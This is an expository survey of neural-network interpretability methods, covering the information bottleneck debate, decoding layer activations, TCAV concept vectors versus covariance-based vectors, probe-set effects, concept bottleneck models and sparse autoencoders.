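Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, repeated the experiment with the original code, which estimates mutual information by sorting each neuron's output into 30 equal bins. They also saw compression in the original network, which used tanh neurons, whose outputs level off at −1 and +1. When they replaced the tanh with a ReLU, the information about the input only rose.

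Let a single neuron compute $\tanh(wX)$, where $X$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. With $w = 1$, about 9% of outputs fall in the two outermost bins. With $w = 10$, 87% do, and with $w = 100$, 99% do. At that point the binned output takes one of two equally likely values almost every time, so it carries about 1 bit. Yet the exact output still determines $X$ for any nonzero weight. Saxe and colleagues point out that the mutual information of such a network is generally infinite unless someone adds bins or noise, and the network itself uses neither.

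They also found that linear networks could do well on new data without compressing, and that compression didn't depend on the randomness of ordinary training. According to *Information Bottleneck* (2021), a public response to their paper accused them of not knowing how to estimate mutual information. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, used bins that adapt to the activations and did find compression in neurons whose output doesn't level off. But the amount varied greatly between random starts, and only compression in the last layer was associated with better performance on new data. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) cites further evidence of compression, including a study by Darlow and Storkey on ImageNet. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) calls the evidence inconclusive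 and many earlier analyses unreliable.

Even a real compression phase wouldn't guarantee that a layer had discarded the irrelevant information, because a fall in the total information it holds about the input doesn't show which information it lost. Saxe and colleagues therefore also studied inputs with separate relevant and irrelevant parts. The hidden layers lost information about the irrelevant part, but this happened while the network was fitting the labels, and the total could keep rising.

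In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) train a linear decoder to reconstruct the small input patches of a layer from that layer's output. They measure the share of the patches' variance that the decoder recovers, rather than mutual information. In seven of nine ImageNet networks, this share fell from about 100% in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last, excluding layers that read one position at a time. In EfficientNet-B0, it rose from 49% to 79% at the last such layer.

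Much of this loss seems to come from the width of the layers. The share recovered was lower where a layer had few outputs compared with the number of directions in which its input varied, with rank correlations from −0.55 to −0.91. The linear decoder didn't consistently recover less from trained layers than from random ones. Its results are only a lower limit on what can be recovered, since larger decoders recovered more from narrow layers.

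### What a classifier keeps and an autoencoder keeps

Schneider and Vlachos (2022), in *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts*, turn a layer's activations back into a picture to show what the layer retains. Their method, ClaDec, freezes a trained classifier and trains a decoder to rebuild the input from one of its layers. Decoders also blur pictures by themselves, so the researchers compare the result with that of an autoencoder of the same design, whose encoder and decoder are both trained to rebuild the picture. If a detail survives in the autoencoder's picture but not in ClaDec's, the classifier's layer doesn't preserve it well.

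They then trained new classifiers on the rebuilt pictures. The table gives results for a ResNet on CIFAR-100.

| Layer | Error of ClaDec's pictures | Error of the autoencoder's pictures | Accuracy using ClaDec's pictures | Accuracy using the autoencoder's pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third from last | 0.014 | 0.001 | 60.1% | 58.3% |
| Second from last | 0.057 | 0.002 | 60.2% | 53.2% |
| Last | 0.185 | 0.071 | 38.9% | 50.8% |

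Before the last layer, ClaDec's pictures were less like the originals but more useful for classification. The classifier had therefore preserved relevant detail better than irrelevant detail, but some irrelevant detail remained. For a photograph of a palm tree on a beach, ClaDec's picture from the top layer showed greenery in place of the sand but kept the blue sky.

A rebuilt picture can also show details that the layer didn't record. A decoder that minimises squared error draws the average of the pictures that fit the activations. If a layer recorded only "toy", and 70% of toys lay on the carpet, the decoder would draw a background blend that was 70% carpet, even for a toy on grass. The comparison with the autoencoder doesn't prevent this, because its activations record the actual background.

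Training made one classifier's layer harder to decode. The decoder's error was 5.4 when the classifier had random weights, 6.6 after four rounds of training and 6.1 after 64. Schneider and Vlachos attribute the low initial error to random projections, which tend to preserve the distances between pictures. A layer can therefore hold a great deal of recognisable structure before any training.

### Concept vectors and the TCAV test

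A concept vector is a direction in a layer's activations that stands for a human concept, such as stripes. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2018), Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced a way to test whether a class depends on such a concept, called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). The test has five steps:

1. Collect pictures with the concept and pictures without it. These are the probe pictures.
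2. Run them through the network and record the activations $a(x)$ at a chosen layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations. Its weights are the concept vector $h$.
4. For each picture to explain, calculate the gradient of the class score with respect to the activations, and multiply it by $h$:

$$\text{sensitivity}(x) = \nabla_a S_c(x) \cdot h$$

5. Count the fraction of pictures with a positive sensitivity. This is the TCAV score.

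If the gradient is (0.5, −0.2) and the concept vector is (1, 1), the sensitivity is 0.3, so adding a little of the concept would raise the class score. A TCAV score near 1 means the concept raises the class score for nearly all the pictures, and a TCAV score near 0 means it lowers the class score for nearly all of them. A concept that strongly raises the class score for half the pictures and strongly lowers it for the others gets 0.5, which people usually read as no influence. Because the test counts only the signs of the sensitivities, a sensitivity of 0.001 in every picture gives a TCAV score of 1.

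Kim and colleagues guard against chance results by repeating the procedure with random pictures in place of the concept pictures. A concept passes only if its scores differ significantly from the random ones. A concept whose vector consistently points in the wrong direction can still pass.

### Why a separating vector turns away from its concept

The weights in step 3 are a filter, so they may include whatever helps remove noise. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, demonstrate the consequences with two neurons whose activations are

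$$a = t\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} + d + \varepsilon\begin{pmatrix}\sin\tau\\-\cos\tau\end{pmatrix}$$

Here $t$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not, so the true concept direction is (1, 0). The noise $d$ has variance $\sigma^2$ in each neuron, and $\varepsilon$ is an unrelated disturbance with variance 1, whose direction depends on the angle $\tau$. The vector that best separates the two groups is proportional to

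$$\left(1,\ \frac{\sin\tau\cos\tau}{\sigma^2+\cos^2\tau}\right)$$

The paper's appendix gives the second number the opposite sign, because it omits a minus sign from the covariance. With $\tau = 45°$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, the second number is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, and the vector points 40 degrees away from the concept. The disturbance moves the two neurons by equal and opposite amounts, so adding 0.83 of the second neuron cancels most of it:

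| | True direction (1, 0) | Separating vector (1, 0.83) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the group averages | 1 | 1 |
| Variance within each group | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Activations classified correctly | 74% | 88% |

The second neuron is a suppressor. A separating vector that uses it detects the concept better but shows less accurately which way the activations move when the concept appears.

As an alternative, Pahde and colleagues use the covariance between the activations and the concept label:

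$$h = \frac{\text{Cov}(a, t)}{\text{Var}(t)} = \bar{a}_{\text{with}} - \bar{a}_{\text{without}}$$

This is the pattern. For a yes-or-no concept, it equals the difference between the two group averages. The disturbance averages to zero in both groups, so the pattern is (1, 0) at every angle, apart from sampling error.

The wrong direction can reverse the conclusion of a TCAV test. In a second example, the network's score is $a_1 - a_2$ and the concept direction is (1, 1), so adding the concept doesn't change the score. A separating vector of length 1 that is 40 degrees from the concept direction has a sensitivity of about +0.9 or −0.9, depending on which way it is rotated. The network's gradient is the same for every picture, so the TCAV score is 1 or 0, which looks like decisive evidence about a concept that has no effect on the network's output.

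The covariance vector has an average sensitivity of zero here. But with a limited number of pictures, it would never be exactly perpendicular to the gradient, so the TCAV score would still be 0 or 1. To avoid this, the test would have to use the size of the sensitivity as well as its sign.

Correcting for covariance removes only variation that is unrelated to the concept. Suppose the concept is "toy", one neuron detects toys, and a second detects the carpet, which appears with 70% of toys and 5% of other things. The difference between the average activations for toys and for other things is (1, 0.65), which points 33 degrees away from the toy neuron's direction, (1, 0). Carefully chosen probe pictures could prevent this, for example by showing toys and other things on the same surfaces. Pahde and colleagues leave separating correlated concepts to future work.

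### Covariance vectors in real networks

The researchers tested the two kinds of vector on pictures to which they had added concepts themselves, so that they knew the concept direction. They printed timestamps on 1% of the melanoma pictures in a collection of skin lesions, and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group. They also made pictures of artificial birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as a beak or a wing, with the other parts chosen at random. They took the true direction to be the change in the activations when they added the concept to a picture.

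At all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and on all three data sets, the covariance vectors were closer to the true direction, but the separating vectors were better at telling the groups apart. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the covariance vectors, because a difference between group averages estimates almost the same thing as the average change within pictures.

On the bird data, every network had to use the defining parts, so the TCAV score should have been far from 0.5. The covariance vectors put it as far from 0.5 as possible for VGG16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, but the separating vectors did so only for ResNet-18. This distance ignores the direction of the influence, so it would also be at its maximum if a wing seemed to make a network less likely to predict the wing's own class.

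Concept vectors can also help remove shortcuts. Pahde and colleagues fine-tuned networks with a penalty on the squared sensitivity to the timestamp, then tested them on clean pictures and on pictures that all had a timestamp. For ResNet-18, the results were:

| Vector used in the penalty | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy with timestamps |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 84% | 54% |
| Separating vector (support vector machine) | 82% | 59% |
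| Covariance vector | 76% | 73% |

The covariance vector removed far more of the shortcut but lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 8 points, possibly because its direction also encoded signs of melanoma, the only class with timestamps in training. In VGG16, accuracy on clean pictures fell only from 82% to 80%. The timestamp's share of a layer-wise relevance propagation map fell from 62% to 26%, while the best separating vector reduced it to 54%.

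For real band-aids in the skin pictures, all the corrections left ResNet-18 with nearly the same accuracy. That network had hardly relied on band-aids before the corrections. The researchers still recommend using separating vectors to decide whether a picture contains a concept, since this is what such vectors do best.

### How the probe pictures change the explanation

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) used two sets of probe images, ADE20k and Pascal, to explain the same ResNet-18, which recognises 365 kinds of scene. Both sets have labels for objects and parts. The main concepts for a hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal.

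The researchers also used each collection to name the concept that most activates each neuron. Of 123 neurons, 60 got very different names, such as "pool table" from one collection and "horse" from the other. For the same 32 concepts, vectors learned from the two collections had an average cosine similarity of about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Yet both sets of vectors detected their concepts well, with an average AUROC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal.

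Suppose the two-neuron example had a second set of probe pictures with the same concept direction but with the disturbance running the other way, at $\tau = -45°$. The separating vector becomes (1, −0.83), and its cosine similarity to the first is 0.18. Each vector correctly classifies 88% of the activations from its own set but only 64% of those from the other. The covariance vector is (1, 0) in both sets. Differences in distracting variation could therefore explain much of the disagreement between ADE20k and Pascal, though differences in what each collection labels as a "box" or a "bag" probably contribute too. Repeating the comparison with covariance vectors would help separate these causes.

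Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using probe pictures that resemble the network's training pictures. They also found that many concepts were harder for a network to learn than the classes those concepts were supposed to explain. On a scale where 100 is perfect detection, the class "bathroom" scored 43.3, while its five main concepts ranged from 39.9 for "toilet" to 9.6 for "screen door". They argue that an explanation can't be correct unless its concepts are easy to learn.

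That requirement seems too strict, because weak cues can be reliable in combination. If nine independent cues each indicate the right class 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 90% of the time. A network could therefore recognise bathrooms better than toilets while using toilets as one cue among several. The finding still counts against explanations that present a few poorly detected objects as the whole basis of a decision.

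They then asked 125 people to mark which concepts were present in a picture and guess which of four classes the network had chosen. A comparison group saw example pictures from each class instead of concepts.

| Explanation | Time per picture | Concepts recognised | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
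| Example pictures | 11.6 seconds | | 60.0% |

The concepts helped people only a little more than examples did, even though the study used only pictures for which applying the explanation correctly gave the network's actual answer. When asked how many concepts they would prefer, 82% of participants chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6% chose 64, though some existing methods use more than 1,000.

### Whether a concept comes from the right region

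A concept bottleneck model predicts human concepts, such as "black wing", from a picture and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. The model may predict "black wing" from something other than the wing, so the concepts may not show which parts of the picture the class depends on. If 95% of the birds with black wings also have black tails, and black tails are rare on other birds, the model can predict "black wing" almost as well from the tail as from the wing.

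In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) changed parts of the input that should be irrelevant to a concept and measured how models' predictions of that concept changed. Many models' predictions shifted, partly because the models couldn't clearly distinguish between concepts.

The model may respond to changes outside the wing because it is correcting for the lighting, so such a response isn't always a mistake. Predicting "black wing" when the wing is white and the tail is black is stronger evidence of a problem.

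A good TCAV score doesn't guarantee that a concept vector is accurate either. In Pahde and colleagues' experiments with artificial birds, every kind of concept vector got a perfect score on ResNet-18, but maps of the vectors' influence didn't locate the birds' defining parts well. On VGG16, the covariance vectors marked the parts clearly, while the separating vectors gave noisy maps that could make a wing look like evidence against its class.

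### Sparse autoencoders

A concept vector can represent only a concept that someone thought to label. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without labels. It rewrites a layer's activations $a$ as a combination of many directions, usually more than the layer has neurons, of which only a few are active for any one input:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e a + b_e), \qquad \hat{a} = W_d z + b_d$$

$$\text{loss} = \lVert a - \hat{a}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

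Each $z_i$ is a latent, and the matching column of $W_d$ is its direction. The first term of the loss penalizes errors in reconstructing the activations, and the second penalizes using many latents at once. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate each latent most and try to name what those inputs share.

Nothing in this loss depends on the network's answer. Suppose the directions are perpendicular and have length 1. Leaving out a direction that is active in a fraction $p$ of inputs, with strength $s$, adds $ps^2$ to the average error:

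| Direction | Active in | Strength | Error if left out | Weight in the toy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | 40% of pictures | 2 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Wind-up key | 2% of pictures | 2 | 0.08 | 5 |

An autoencoder that could represent only one of these would represent the carpet, even though removing the carpet wouldn't change the toy score and removing the key would lower it by 10. A larger autoencoder could represent both, but its latents wouldn't show which of them the network uses.

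Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) found a related bias in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained networks to compute several features of an input and tried to give each feature the same role in the task. Features that were simpler or learned earlier accounted for more of the variation in the activations, even when the networks had learned all the features equally well. So a direction can account for much of the variation in a layer because it was easy to learn. An autoencoder will tend to favour that direction, because capturing high-variation directions reduces its reconstruction error the most.

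In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether the latents depend on the language model's training. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models and on copies of those models with random weights. They then had another language model describe what activates each latent, and scored the latent by how well the description predicted its activity on new text. In many settings, latents from the trained and random models got similar scores.

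This makes sense because text has plenty of structure before any network processes it. A random network gives each word its own activations, so a latent that responds to one word is easy to describe accurately. A high average score therefore can't show that latents from a trained network reflect something the network learned. As in the randomisation tests for heat maps, though, the result doesn't prove that those latents are meaningless. Heap and colleagues recommend comparing every result with one from a random network and measuring how abstract the latents are.

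Latents also depend on the autoencoder's random initialization. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only about 30% of the latents matched between large autoencoders that differed only in initialization. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used latents to detect labelled properties of text, but these detectors didn't consistently outperform simple ones that read the activations directly.

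The best evidence in favour of sparse autoencoders comes from changing a latent and observing the output. In 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic strengthened a latent in one of their language models that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model began to mention the bridge in unrelated conversations. So the latent's direction can influence what the model writes. But the researchers had raised the latent well beyond its usual range, so the experiment tells us less about how much the model relies on that direction in ordinary text. A closer test of that reliance is to remove the latent where it is naturally active and measure how much the output changes.
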